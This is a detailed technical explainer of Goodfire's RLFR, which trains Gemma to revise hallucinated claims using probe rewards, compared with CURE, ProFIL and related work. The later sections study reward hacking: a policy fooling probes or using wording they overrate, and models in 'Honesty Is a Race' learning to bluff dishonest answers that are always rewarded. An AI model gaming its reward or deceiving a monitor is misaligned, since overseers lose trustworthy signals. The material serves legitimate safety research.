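Training doesn't always improve how well confidence scores rank claims. On biographies, the base model's token probabilities had a slightly higher AUC (0.691) than CURE's trained confidences (0.676). Liu and Wang attribute the base model's good calibration figures there to uniformly low confidence, which could explain a small calibration error but not a high AUC.

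A threshold of 0.8 also doesn't guarantee that 80% of the remaining claims are true. After CURE's full training, only 24.6% of the claims in biographies by Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, were correct. Goren and colleagues use labelled answers to choose the threshold. For each claim, they find the lowest threshold at which the system either outputs a correct version or deletes the claim. To aim for a 10% error rate, they pick a threshold high enough for about 90% of the claims. In their tests, error rates were close to the target on average, but further from it when the threshold came from a different benchmark.

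The reasons CURE's model gives for its doubts are not reliable evidence of how it arrived at them. During training, the larger model wrote these reasons after seeing which claims the checker had rejected, under instructions to phrase them as personal doubt. The sample in those instructions wrongly marks as false the statement that lithium ions move from cathode to anode when a battery charges. The sample revision lowers the statement's confidence to 0.1 and adds that the two directions are easy to confuse. RLFR uses a probe to decide which claims the model should retract or correct. The probe can also learn from wrong labels, but it doesn't require the model to explain its doubts.

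## How Goodfire's RLFR finds and revises doubtful claims

Goodfire published RLFR (Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards) in February 2026 and built it on Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. Probes on Gemma's activations flag claims that are probably false, the model reconsiders each one, and other probes score its attempts to correct them. Goodfire trained the probes on labels that a stronger model produced with web search, but the finished system answers without searching.

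### Flagging false details as the model writes

The detection half of RLFR extends *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), in which Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to score every token of a long answer during generation. Checkers such as FActScore rewrite an answer as separate statements before checking it, so their results no longer line up with the original tokens. Obeso and colleagues instead labelled passages of the original text, mainly names, dates, places and citations. A probe trained on these labels can flag a false name as soon as the model has written it, with almost no extra computation.

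A label covers a whole passage, but the mistake may be in a single token. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong. The training loss therefore has two parts:

loss = (1 − ω) × (error over all tokens) + ω × (error of the highest-scoring token in each passage).

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. Early on, the loss pushes up the score of every token in a false passage. By the end, a false passage needs only one high-scoring token, while every token in a true passage still has to score low.

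A linear probe reached an AUC of 0.87 on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B. Training small adapters inside the model along with the probe raised the AUC to 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached only 0.71. Probes trained on long answers also worked on short questions, but those trained on short answers did much worse on long ones.

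These AUCs measure agreement with imperfect labels, which Claude 4 Sonnet produced using web search. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure caught 729 of 904 and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered details. They used the probes mainly for detection, though they also tried having the system decline to answer when the risk of hallucination was high. RLFR also revises individual claims.

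### Five million labelled claims

Both projects use LongFact++, a set of prompts that Obeso and colleagues created by expanding an earlier set, LongFact, about tenfold. The prompts ask about technical topics, famous people and landmark court cases, or ask for citations to the literature. RLFR uses 20,040 of them for training, 1,024 for validation and 999 for testing. The training prompts also cover science, history and geography, but the test prompts cover only biography, medicine, law and citations.

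Each prompt ends with a request for as many specific details as possible. This gives the probes more claims to learn from and discourages vague answers. It probably also makes Gemma hallucinate more than it would in ordinary use, so the error rates on these prompts may not apply elsewhere.

Prasad and colleagues labelled the claims in three steps:

1. Gemma wrote four answers to each of the 21,064 training and validation prompts. After failed requests to the grader, 76,849 answers remained.
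2. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted every claim that someone could check, with instructions to include too many rather than too few.
3. Gemini checked each claim twice with web search. A claim kept its label only if both checks agreed, and otherwise counted as undecided.

| Label | Claims | Share | Average per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 3.26 million | 65.5% | 42 |
| Not supported | 1.14 million | 22.9% | 15 |
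| Undecided | 0.58 million | 11.6% | 8 |

A claim counts as supported only if it is true and fits its context. Gemini marked a mention of *Carlson v. Green*, a real Supreme Court case, as "not supported" because it was irrelevant to the user's question about a different case.

Checking each claim twice removes some random mistakes, but both checks use the same model and instructions, so a misleading web page could easily produce the same wrong label twice. Prasad and colleagues also checked over 500 examples of these labels and the later revision grades by hand, but they don't report how many were wrong.

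### Finding claims and judging them

Two probes monitor the answer. The localization probe uses activations from layer 20 of Gemma's 48 layers to mark where each claim begins and ends. It estimates the probability that each token belongs to the same claim as the one before it. In "born in Szeged in 1931", the probabilities should be high within "born in Szeged", drop at the second "in", and rise again at "1931". A probe that only predicted whether a token belongs to some claim would merge the birthplace and the year. Because the boundaries depend on context, the probe is a small transformer with four layers and a window of 256 tokens.

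The classification probe then estimates the probability that a marked claim is unsupported. It takes the activations of all the claim's tokens from layers 20 and 30 and combines them using 16 attention heads. For each head,

weight of token t = exp(q · k_t / √d) / (sum of the same expression over all tokens),

z = Σ (weight of token t) × v_t.

Here k_t and v_t are learned linear transformations of the token's activation vector, q is a learned list of numbers, and d is its length. A final linear layer turns the heads' outputs z into a probability. If the activations at "Lasker" carry the clearest sign of an error, the heads can learn to give that token most of the weight. This solves the same problem as the two-part loss of Obeso and colleagues, but only after the claim is complete.

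On the validation data, the classification probe reached an AUC of 0.94, and Prasad and colleagues found its scores well calibrated. This test was easier than actual use because Gemini had already marked the claim boundaries and the activations came from the untrained Gemma. In use, the localization probe marks the boundaries and the activations come from the trained policy. The probes then miss a substantial share of the false claims.

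The AUC of 0.94 is also hard to compare with the 0.90 that Obeso and colleagues report, because the models and graders differ. Obeso and colleagues also counted undecided details as hallucinations, whereas RLFR's probe predicts only whether a claim is "not supported". Part of either AUC may come from recognizing kinds of claim that are often wrong, such as citations, rather than individual errors.

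Prasad and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model might write a claim that its own activations indicate is doubtful. Models also write fiction, so Gemma may not treat a prompt as a request for strictly true statements. Its earlier training may have rewarded confident prose, since fact-checking during training is expensive. The parts of the network that check a fact may also have little influence on the parts that write it. The RLFR experiments do not test these conjectures.

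### Grading Gemma's revisions

To train probes that score revisions, Prasad and colleagues needed examples of good and bad ones. They asked Gemma to maintain, correct or retract each of the 1.14 million unsupported claims. Gemma tried to correct 47.7% of them, maintained 39.5% and retracted 12.8%. Gemini then graded the corrections and retractions, again using web search.

The table gives the share of each outcome in this data. The examples come from the trained policy's answers and from the grading instructions.

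| Action | Outcome | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Fixed | 14.7% | Replaces an invented 1984 book by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant with the statement that he published his ideas in research papers |
| Correct | New error | 3.1% | Withdraws an invented trade ruling on Canadian dairy products, then wrongly denies that formal panels rule on such disputes |
| Correct | Failed fix | 72.9% | Rejects an invented memoir by the comedian Marc Maron, but adds that he has never published a book, which is false |
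| Correct | Only retracted | 5.2% | Denies that an early computer had a "supervector pipeline", without a replacement |
| Correct | Wrongly maintained | 4.2% | Moves the start of the COVID-19 pandemic from "early 2018" to March 2018 |
| Retract | Correct retraction | 69.4% | Withdraws the claim that the EU blocked a merger of Siemens and Alstom's rail businesses in 2005 (it did so in 2019) |
| Retract | Incorrect retraction | 30.0% | Doubts that the tax case *Eisner v. Macomber* exists, when only the details about the parties were false |
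| Retract | No retraction | 0.6% | Repeats that Mount Everest is in Japan |

Including the claims that Gemma wrongly maintained, only about 16% of its attempts ended in a fix or a correct retraction. A single revision from the untrained model is therefore unlikely to help, even when someone has already found the false claim.

Gemini's grades are not entirely consistent. The dairy and Maron revisions both reject an invented detail and add a new error, yet Gemini put them in different categories. This matters little for choosing revisions, because the system uses only the probability of "fixed", and both categories count as failures.

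A more important problem is that a "fixed" claim, though more accurate than the original, can be too vague to give the reader the missing fact. In an answer on cardiac arrest, the model cited an invented traffic accident at a particular motorway exit as an example of severe blood loss. The revision replaced the accident with general causes, such as internal bleeding, and Gemini graded the claim as fixed. Another successful revision replaced an invented study with a reference to "numerous studies". These replacements resemble the abstractions of Goren and colleagues, which give up detail to avoid errors.

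### The four probes

The correction and retraction probes learned to predict these grades. Both use the same kind of attention as the classification probe, but they take activations from the revision and output one probability for each outcome. To offset the different success rates, "fixed" examples counted double in training and correct retractions counted half.

| Probe | Gemma layers | Architecture | Target |
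|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | 20 | Transformer with 4 layers and 8 heads | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the one before it |
| Classification | 20 and 30 | Attention probe with 16 heads | Whether a claim is unsupported |
| Correction | 20 | Attention probe with 32 heads | Which of five outcomes a correction has |
| Retraction | 20 and 30 | Attention probe with 8 heads | Which of three outcomes a retraction has |

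Prasad and colleagues argue that simple probes can learn only a limited range of rules, so they have to rely on information the model already represents. All four probes are tiny compared with Gemma, but they are more flexible than the linear probe described in the first section. The AUC of 0.94 is therefore good evidence that Gemma's activations contain information about errors, but it doesn't show that a single direction in those activations represents falsehood.

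### Why corrections and retractions need separate probes

Suppose an answer wrongly gives Martin Luther King's birthplace as Tampa Bay instead of Atlanta. Replacing the claim with an admission of not knowing his birthplace and advice to check it is a good retraction, but it fails as a correction because it gives no other birthplace. "I'm not sure about that" fails even as a retraction because the reader can't tell which detail is in doubt.

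A probe that judged only whether a revision is true could not make these distinctions. Neither retraction contains anything false, so both would score well regardless of what the model was trying to do.

A single probe for overall success would usually give retractions the higher score, even when the model could have given the right fact, because Gemma's retractions succeeded almost five times as often as its corrections. With separate probes, the system can compare corrections with other corrections. Separate probes also matter in training, where a single score could teach the model to retract everything.

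### The inference loop

With revisions inserted into the text, RLFR produces an answer as follows:

1. The model writes an answer, up to a length limit.
2. The localization probe marks the claims, and the classification probe scores each one.
3. If no claim scores above 0.7, the system outputs the answer. Otherwise it selects the earliest claim above 0.7, even if a later one has a higher score.
4. In a separate prompt, the system shows the model the question, the text up to this claim and the claim itself. It asks the model to choose between "maintain", "correct" and "retract" and to write a short passage that carries out the choice.
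5. The model samples N responses to this prompt (32 in the main experiments).
6. The system takes the action that most of the responses chose.
7. Among the responses with that action, it keeps the one with the highest probe score. This is the probability of "fixed" for a correction and of "correct retraction" for a retraction.
8. The system inserts the chosen passage directly after the claim, and the model continues writing from there. If the action is "maintain", it inserts nothing.
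9. The probes scan the text that follows, and the loop repeats until no claim scores above 0.7, the system has made 30 interventions, or the answer reaches its length limit.

The prompt in step 4 presents the model's own answer as a student's, with a claim that a grader flagged as possibly false. The model should maintain the claim only if it is certain the claim is right, correct it only if it knows the specific truth, and otherwise retract it. The passages it writes must read as if the original writer had noticed the mistake, and many begin with "...actually, let me check that."

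The system leaves the false claim in the answer and puts the revision directly after it. The model then writes a new continuation that takes the revision into account. This may prevent later claims that would have built on the error, which is a good reason to start with the earliest flagged claim. The system can also store the revisions separately and leave the answer unchanged, but then they don't affect later text.

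The system chooses the action by a vote among the responses, then uses the probe scores to choose the wording. Suppose 17 of 32 responses are corrections, 12 are retractions and three maintain the claim. If the best correction scores 0.35 and the best retraction 0.92, the system still inserts the correction. This is somewhat reasonable, because retractions succeed more often and a direct comparison of scores would favour them. But the system can therefore insert a correction that the probe rates as likely to fail, even when a high-scoring retraction is available.

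This process takes a lot of computation. Responses averaged about 180 tokens during training, so generating 32 of them to revise a single claim uses nearly 5,800 tokens, more than the 4,096-token limit on the answers in the training data. The model can generate the 32 responses in parallel, but it has to handle the flagged claims one after another, since each revision changes the text that follows.

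### A correction and a failed retraction in the same answer

Goodfire has put selected answers online in a viewer that highlights the flagged claims and their revisions. An example in the RLFR paper shows how the loop can go wrong. A user asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, and the model began its answer with a heading about a "raid" on a logging operation.

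The classification probe flagged the heading, and the system inserted a correction. According to the correction, there had been no raid on a logging operation, and the government had seized company records over possible tax violations. Gemini graded this correction as fixed.

The model continued from the correction and soon wrote that federal agents suspected the company of breaking federal tax laws, elaborating on the tax violations that the correction had introduced. The probes don't check inserted passages, so they could flag the idea only after the model repeated it.

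This time, the system inserted a retraction denying any knowledge of the case, which the answer had just described. A good retraction would have expressed doubt about the tax investigation. From then on, the model alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

Prasad and colleagues don't give the votes or probe scores for this answer, so the cause is unclear. Perhaps the retraction probe gave a bad candidate a high score, or perhaps every retraction among the candidates denied knowing the case. Better scoring would solve only the first problem.

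Answers derailed like this in about 3% of cases, typically after an incorrect early revision contradicted the question's premise. RLFR's training does not prepare the model for text that already contains its own revisions. Prasad and colleagues expect training on such text, together with a stronger base model, to solve the problem. An earlier version had a related fault: the probe flagged the text immediately after each revision, and the answer got stuck in a loop. Adding line breaks after each inserted passage stopped this.

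### No basis for defending a true claim

The classification probe also flags some true claims. Even if the probe is well calibrated, a claim that scores just above 0.7 has almost a 30% chance of being true. When a flagged claim is true, the right response is to maintain it. But Prasad and colleagues trained the correction and retraction probes only on revisions of claims that Gemini had marked as unsupported, so every decision to maintain a claim in the training data was a mistake.

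When a response maintains a claim, the system scores it by the correction probe's probability of "fixed". Maintaining a claim fixes nothing, so the score is a poor indication of whether the claim was true. This doesn't affect the choice of action at inference, where a true claim survives if most of the 32 responses maintain it. But its survival then depends entirely on the model, which is instructed not to maintain anything it isn't certain of and gets no reward in training for maintaining true claims.

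In one of 20 randomly selected revisions in the paper, the answer mentioned a sculptor named Antoine Moreau who refuses to finish a statue, apparently as an invented example for a point of contract law. The grader did not flag the claim, but the system added a correction saying that no sculptor of that name was known to have made such a statue.

The correction probe may even favour this kind of mistake. Seven of the 20 revisions were graded "fixed", and five of those seven deny that something exists, such as a book, a study or a perfumer. If the training data has the same pattern, the probe could learn that a confident denial usually indicates a successful correction. It would not learn when a denial is wrong, because the claim was false in every example.

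Adding true claims to the training data would be a natural remedy. The grading scheme already has labels for them, "stable" if the model maintains a true claim and "unstable" if it changes one, but Prasad and colleagues used these only for evaluation. Because both labels follow from the claim's original label and the model's action, producing such examples would require more responses from Gemma but no more web searches.

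## How RLFR trains the model on probe scores

In training, the model revises flagged claims from its own answers, as it does at inference. The correction and retraction probes supply the reward, and the updates apply only to the revisions. Training doesn't directly reward the model for writing fewer false claims in its first drafts, so any improvement there is a side effect.

### One training step

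Training starts with three identical copies of Gemma. The policy is the copy that changes. A frozen copy supplies the activations that the probes read, and it also judges how well the revisions are written. The third copy is a reference for measuring how far the policy has moved. Each update uses a batch of 32,768 revisions, which the system produces as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 32 prompts.
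2. The frozen copy processes the answers, and the localization and classification probes flag claims that score at least 0.7.
3. The system picks 1,024 flagged claims at random, about two per answer, and as many again in reserve.
4. The policy writes 32 revisions of each claim.
5. The frozen copy checks the form of each revision, and the correction or retraction probe scores its content. Together these determine the reward.
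6. From each reward, the system subtracts the average for all 32 revisions of the same claim. The difference is the revision's advantage.
7. The update makes revisions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If all 32 revisions of a claim get the same reward, comparing them provides no training signal for the policy, so the system uses a claim from the reserve instead.

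Prasad and colleagues are inconsistent about which model produces the revisions in step 4. They name the base model in their appendix, but the policy in their main text and diagram. The policy is more plausible, because this kind of training normally reinforces a model's own samples.

RLFR divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch, whereas standard GRPO uses the standard deviation of each group. As a result, a claim whose revisions all score about the same has little influence on the update.

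The system collects four batches before the policy writes new answers, so the later updates use revisions from a slightly older policy. To compensate, the algorithm gives more weight to tokens that the current policy is more likely to write than the older one was, up to a factor of four. It also applies a small penalty when the policy moves away from the reference copy. After 192 updates, the system replaces the reference with the current policy, so the penalty slows the drift more than it limits how far the policy can move in total.

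### The reward rules

The frozen copy's checks concern only the form of a revision. The probes judge whether it is right.

| Revision | Reward |
|---|---|
| Illegible, badly formatted or too long | −0.2 |
| Too vague, or mentions the "student" or "grader" from the prompt | 0 |
| Takes a different action from the one it announced | 0 |
| Specific correction | Probability of "fixed", limited to between 0.1 and 0.95 |
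| Correction with less detail than the original claim | The same, but at most 0.65 |
| Specific retraction | 0.65 × (probability of "correct retraction" − λ), with the difference limited to between 0.1 and 0.95 |

The lower limit for less detailed corrections should discourage the vague replacements described in the last section, but some of those examples came from the trained policy, so it didn't eliminate them.

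The highest possible retraction reward is 0.95 × 0.65, or about 0.62, although Prasad and colleagues call 0.65 the cap. A detailed correction therefore earns more than any retraction once its probability of "fixed" exceeds 0.62. A specific correction that is almost certainly wrong still earns 0.1, while a vague one earns nothing.

The multiplier λ keeps the policy from retracting everything. It starts at 0 and changes during training according to

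new λ = λ + 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4).

If 70% of the valid revisions are retractions, λ rises by 0.06, which lowers the reward for every retraction. If fewer than 40% are retractions, λ falls.

Without λ, a retraction would usually receive a higher reward than a correction. If the probes' average scores matched the base model's success rates of 14.7% for corrections and 69.4% for retractions, the average reward would be about 0.15 for a correction and 0.65 × 0.69, or 0.45, for a retraction. The two rewards would be equal if λ were about 0.47.

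### Three revisions of one claim

Suppose an answer gives Martin Luther King's birthplace as Tampa Bay, λ is 0.1, and the policy writes three revisions (the probe scores are invented):

| Revision | Probe score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says he was born in Atlanta, not Tampa Bay | 0.80 | 0.80 | +0.36 |
| Withdraws Tampa Bay and admits not knowing his birthplace | 0.90 | 0.65 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.52 | +0.08 |
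| "I'm not sure about that" | Not used | 0 | −0.44 |

The average reward is 0.44, so the update would encourage both the correction and the specific retraction. With λ at 0.5, the retraction's reward would be only 0.26 and its advantage would be −0.09, so the update would discourage it slightly. A correction to "Georgia" would probably count as less detailed, which would limit its reward to 0.65.

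If the model instead doesn't know where King was born, its corrections would name various wrong cities and might score 0.1 each, so the retraction would score higher even with λ at 0.5. The policy can therefore learn to correct a claim when it knows the right answer and retract it otherwise, as long as the probe can distinguish the two cases.

### What changed over 360 updates

The table shows results on the test prompts, averaged over three seeds. Here the system used one revision per claim and left the answers unchanged. The "fixed" and "retracted" columns show shares of the false claims that the probes flagged. The last column shows the share of wrongly flagged true claims that the model maintained.

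| Updates | Fixed | Correctly retracted | False claims per answer | True claims maintained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% | 12.9% | 17.5 | 37% |
| 60 | 2.6% | 50.3% | 17.5 | 5% |
| 96 | 9.9% | 20.9% | 17.3 | Under 1% |
| 180 | 12.4% | 31.9% | 16.4 | Under 1% |
| 300 | 13.5% | 42.8% | About 15.5 | Under 1% |
| 360 | 16.5% | 35.7% | 15.8 | Under 1% |

The policy first learned to retract claims. After 60 updates, it successfully handled 53% of the flagged false claims but fixed fewer of them than the base model had. By update 96, correct retractions had fallen by more than half and fixes had almost quadrupled, as expected with a rising λ.

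The combined success rate was 52% after 360 updates, no higher than after 60. The additional training replaced some retractions with corrections. It also improved the first drafts, even though the training rewarded only revisions. False claims per answer fell by 10% between the start and the end of training, while the total number of claims stayed at about 63. This improvement had levelled off by update 300, although the share of fixed claims was still rising.

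At the end of training, the share of fixed claims ranged from 13% to 20% across seeds, and the share of correct retractions from 29% to 43%.

Maintaining a claim earns no reward, so the policy almost entirely stopped doing it, even when the claim was true. It wrongly revised about 1.3 true claims per answer and fixed or correctly retracted about five false ones. This is a net improvement, but readers cannot tell which revisions are mistaken.

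### Imitation and self-grading

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts, is a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. Prasad and colleagues first fine-tuned Gemma on the data for the correction probe. After 1,000 to 3,000 updates, the share of fixed claims had risen by only about 2% to 4%.

They later fine-tuned the model on both corrections and retractions, for 2,756 updates of 128 examples. This is almost exactly two passes through the 176,537 successful revisions in the data, so the model probably wasn't trained on the failed ones. When the system inserted the fine-tuned model's revisions into the answers, hallucinations fell by 39.4% overall, compared with 58% for RLFR with best-of-32 selection. With the answers left unchanged and a single revision per claim, the reductions were 9.6% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for RLFR. The fine-tuned model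 retracted about three times as many claims as it corrected.

Fine-tuning did not improve the first drafts. Prasad and colleagues report a change of −0.01%, but their other figures add up to the stated totals only if the change was about −1.3%. They probably labelled the fraction −0.01 as a percentage.

The comparison comes from a single seed and doesn't isolate the benefit of reinforcement learning. RLFR's 360 updates used 11.8 million revisions, more than 60 times as many as the fine-tuning data contained. Producing that many labelled examples for fine-tuning would have been extremely expensive. The result is therefore better evidence that a cheap reward helps than that reinforcement learning itself does.

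Gemma's own written judgements are another cheap source of rewards. In an earlier version of the project, Prasad and colleagues asked Gemma to grade revisions in words and trained a policy on the grades. The policy hallucinated more after this training, which they attribute to the grades being a poor guide to which revisions were good. They did not repeat the experiment with the current version because it was expensive.

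This failure doesn't show that activations were essential to RLFR's success. The probes were trained on about 660,000 revisions that Gemini had graded, whereas Gemma was only prompted to write grades. A fairer comparison would use a reward model that reads only the text but is trained on the same graded revisions.

### The cost of the rewards

Prasad and colleagues estimate what the first 300 updates would have cost with Gemini and web search as the source of rewards:

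32,768 revisions × 300 updates × $0.035 per search request = $344,064.

For the probes, they multiply the 12.43 hours that the system spent computing rewards by the price of the hardware:

12.43 hours × 128 GPUs × $2.40 per GPU-hour = $3,818.

The probes are about 90 times cheaper by this calculation. The estimate for Gemini is conservative in that it covers only the search fee, assumes Gemini answers instantly, and leaves out the additional revisions that the system would have to grade and then discard. But Gemini's rewards would presumably be more accurate, so training might need fewer updates to reach the same result.

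The $3,818 also excludes the cost of building the probes, for which Gemini checked about five million claims twice, in groups of ten, and graded about 660,000 revisions. At the same price per request, these roughly 1.65 million requests would cost around $58,000. With that cost included, the probes are between five and six times cheaper for a single run, and the advantage grows with each additional run that reuses them.

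On Goodfire's website, Prasad and colleagues give a lower cost for the probes, about $2,500 for roughly 360 updates, and say the same budget would pay for three to five updates with Gemini as the grader. By the paper's figures, 360 updates with the probes would cost about $4,600, and $2,500 would pay for only two updates with Gemini, at $1,147 each. These discrepancies are small compared with the difference in cost between the two methods.

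### Learning to please the probe

A probe's score is only a proxy for accuracy, so a policy trained on it may learn to get high scores without becoming more accurate. Its activations could change so that the probe scores false text as true, or it could learn to use wording that the probe scores too highly.

RLFR's frozen copy guards against the first possibility. During training, the frozen copy processes the policy's text, and the probes read the copy's activations instead of the policy's own. The policy therefore gains nothing by changing how it represents a claim internally. Prasad and colleagues argue that it has to improve its text instead, and that this turned out to be easier than fooling the probes.

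They also tested whether the probes still work on the trained policy. The system chose among 32 revisions of each claim, once using the policy's activations and once using those of the frozen copy. With the policy's activations, it fixed 22.9% of the flagged false claims and correctly retracted 32.4%. With the frozen copy's, the figures were 22.7% and 32.7%. Part of this agreement is automatic, because a vote among the revisions determines the action before the probes rank anything. But the probes also ranked the revisions within each action about equally well in both cases, so a user can run the trained policy without a second copy of the model for the probes.

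Even with the frozen copy, the policy could still find wording that the probes overrate. The best evidence that it didn't is that Gemini's grades improved during training, even though they weren't part of the reward. But the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, so a revision that misleads Gemini could get a high reward in training and then count as a success in the test.

### Filtering rewards with a frozen probe

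In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) applied an RLFR-style probe to a different problem, "theater", which is their term for reasoning that continues after the model has effectively found its answer. Their method, ProFIL, reads activations from a frozen copy of the base model. They present this as a difference from RLFR, but RLFR's training rewards also come from a frozen copy.

To label the training data, the researchers interrupted each chain of reasoning after every step and made the model answer immediately. They labeled every step after the model's first correct answer as theater. They then trained a probe to recognize these steps and froze it. During GRPO training, a chain whose average probe score was too high received no reward, even if its final answer was right, and was excluded from the update.

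On 131 programming problems, the probe flagged 26.7% of chains after ordinary GRPO and 7.6% after ProFIL. This result is partly circular, because the same probe also filtered the rewards. Parekh and Goyal therefore carried out several other checks:

- GPT-4.1, which did not see the probe's scores, judged 49% of the chains from ordinary GRPO and 73% of those from ProFIL to be free of theater.
- A new probe, trained on the trained policy's activations, flagged 29.0% of chains after ordinary GRPO and 6.9% after ProFIL.
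- The frozen probe separated newly labelled examples with an AUC of 1.0 before, during and after training.

The perfect AUC is surprising because the same probe reached only 0.93 on held-out chains from the base model. The new examples may have been easier. The other two checks are more convincing evidence that the policy changed its reasoning instead of hiding it from the probe.

The results outside programming are less impressive. On school math problems, ordinary GRPO left theater in only about three of 500 chains, so ProFIL had almost nothing to remove. On programming problems, ProFIL solved fewer at the end of training than ordinary GRPO did (18.3% against 21.4%), although it had reached a higher peak during training. Each comparison used one training run per condition.

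ProFIL also limits the reward the policy can get by fooling the probe. A program checks the answer separately, and a chain with a wrong answer gets no reward, regardless of its probe score. RLFR has no such check on whether a correction is true. ProFIL is encouraging evidence for frozen probes in general, but it doesn't test the riskier case in which the probe is the only check on the content.

### Rankings that last longer than thresholds

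*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) describes experiments in which the reward did not use the probe, but training sometimes made the model dishonest. In one task, the model judges whether a program is correct. Tests can confirm a bug but cannot prove that there is none, so the answer "correct" always receives a reward of b. The answer "buggy" receives r if the model supplies an input on which the program fails.

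Suppose the program has a bug and the model can find a suitable input with probability p. Answering "buggy" then earns p × r on average, while bluffing always earns b. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that honesty would survive if

p × r / b > 1.

The tests covered programs, logic puzzles and school math, in seven combinations of task and model. No run above the threshold ended with honesty collapsing, though some runs just above it became less honest at first. Some runs just below it also recovered, because the model got better at finding valid evidence.

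In the logic puzzles, the model had to say whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. The unchecked answer was "yes". Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe before training and then applied it to ten models that had come to answer "yes" almost every time. The probe still ranked the statements well, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99. But its scores had shifted, so at the original threshold it misclassified 55% to 98% of the statements that did not follow.

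RLFR also relies on a fixed threshold, flagging claims that score above 0.7 on the trained policy's activations. The threshold worked about as well after training as before. The probes caught 62% of false claims before training and 61% afterwards, while wrongly flagged claims per answer rose only from 1.2 to 1.3. The collapsed models had changed their behaviour much more than RLFR's policy did, so the threshold would need to be tested again for a longer or harsher training run.

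One of the programming experiments may also explain why RLFR's policy stopped maintaining true claims. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model only on buggy programs, it soon called every program buggy, and its accuracy on correct programs fell from 80% to 0% within 30 updates. RLFR's policy likewise gets no reward for leaving a claim alone.

According to Bottman and Oblomkov, a follow-up from Goodfire (Fel et al., 2026) found that a probe fitted before training stays largely reliable even when its score is used in training, as long as the training signal does not pass through the probe itself. RLFR's design meets this condition.

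### Refitting the probes during training

A frozen probe can become outdated if the property it measures changes along with the model. In *Search-G1*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to use a search engine only when they need it. Their reward uses two probes. The first estimates whether the model could answer a question without searching. The second estimates whether the answer depended on the retrieved documents, meaning that deleting them would change it.

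A correct answer earns a base reward of 1. If the model searched, it also gets a bonus in proportion to

dependence on the documents × (1 − ability to answer without them).

For example, if the probes give 0.9 for dependence and 0.2 for ability, the product is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. If the model could probably have answered alone, with an ability of 0.9, the product is only 0.9 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.09. A correct answer without a search gets a bonus that grows with the estimated ability, and repeated searches reduce the reward.

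The right value for ability changes during training, because the model learns to answer questions it previously had to look up. Cheng and colleagues therefore refit both probes every 25 updates. They run the latest version of the model on 300 separate questions, with and without the documents, and use the results as new labels.

The table shows the probes' AUCs at update 150 on questions that require several facts. The first figure in each cell is for a model with 3 billion parameters, and the second is for one with 7 billion.

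| Probe | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the documents | 0.59 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| Ability to answer without them | 0.48 / 0.50 | 0.79 / 0.80 |

The frozen probe for ability had become no better than guessing, but the effect on the finished models was smaller. Without refitting, accuracy fell by about one point and the models searched about 14% more often. The effect was probably smaller partly because the base reward depends on whether the answer is correct, which Cheng and colleagues could check against known answers.

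RLFR's probes may need refitting less often than these results suggest, because the right label for a claim doesn't change during training. King's birthplace, for example, stays the same however much the model learns. But the policy's writing does change, and a frozen probe may be less reliable on new kinds of revision. Periodic checks by the grader could detect this cheaply. At $35 per thousand search requests, grading 1,000 new revisions after every 50 updates would add about $250 to a 360-update run.

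## What each part of RLFR contributes at inference

Goodfire's main result for RLFR is that the full system produces 58% fewer hallucinations on the test prompts than untrained Gemma writing alone. In the full system, probes monitor the trained model, and after each flagged claim, the best of the model's 32 revisions goes into the answer. Without the probes and revisions, the trained model writes only 10% fewer false claims than untrained Gemma. The largest part of the reduction comes from text written after a revision, and the untrained model gets much of that benefit too.

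### Calculating the reduction

Prasad and colleagues calculate the reduction from average counts per answer. In simplified form, the formula is

reduction = 1 − (F + A − C × s) / F₀.

F₀ is the number of false claims that untrained Gemma writes without revisions. F is the number that the trained model writes when the system inserts revisions, and C is how many of these the probes flag. The revisions fix or correctly retract a share s of the flagged false claims, but the system also wrongly revises A true ones. For the run with random seed 42,

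1 − (9.44 + 0.97 − 5.23 × 0.5898) / 17.46 = 1 − 7.33 / 17.46 = 58%.

The other two seeds give 59% and 57%. Averaged over all three, the count of false claims falls in these stages:

| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, no revisions | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, no revisions | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained model, with revisions inserted | 9.6 | 35 |
| The same, minus false claims successfully revised, plus true claims wrongly revised | 7.4 | 13 |

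The second stage is the in-context reduction, so called because the model writes the later text with the revisions already in its context. It equals

(1 − F / F₁) × (1 − policy reduction),

where F₁ is the trained model's count without revisions and the policy reduction is the 10% from the first stage. The published formula lacks the first pair of brackets. Read literally, it would give 46 points for seed 42 instead of 36, because it would count the trained model's own improvement twice.

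A successfully revised claim counts as removed, but the original wording stays in the answer, followed by the revision. About three of the 9.6 false claims are of this kind. A failed correction can leave two false statements, the original and its replacement. The formula always counts the original, but it counts the replacement only if the grader lists it among the answer's claims.

### How much of the gain needs training

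The same figures also show what happens when parts of the system are missing. All numbers in this table are percentage points.

| System | Model's own improvement | Later text | Revisions themselves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one revision per claim, inserted | 0 | 26 | 5 | 31 |
| Trained, one revision per claim, answer left unchanged | 10 | 0 | 21 | 31 |
| Trained, one revision per claim, inserted | 10 | 35 | 12 | 57 |
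| Trained, best of 32 revisions, inserted | 10 | 35 | 13 | 58 |

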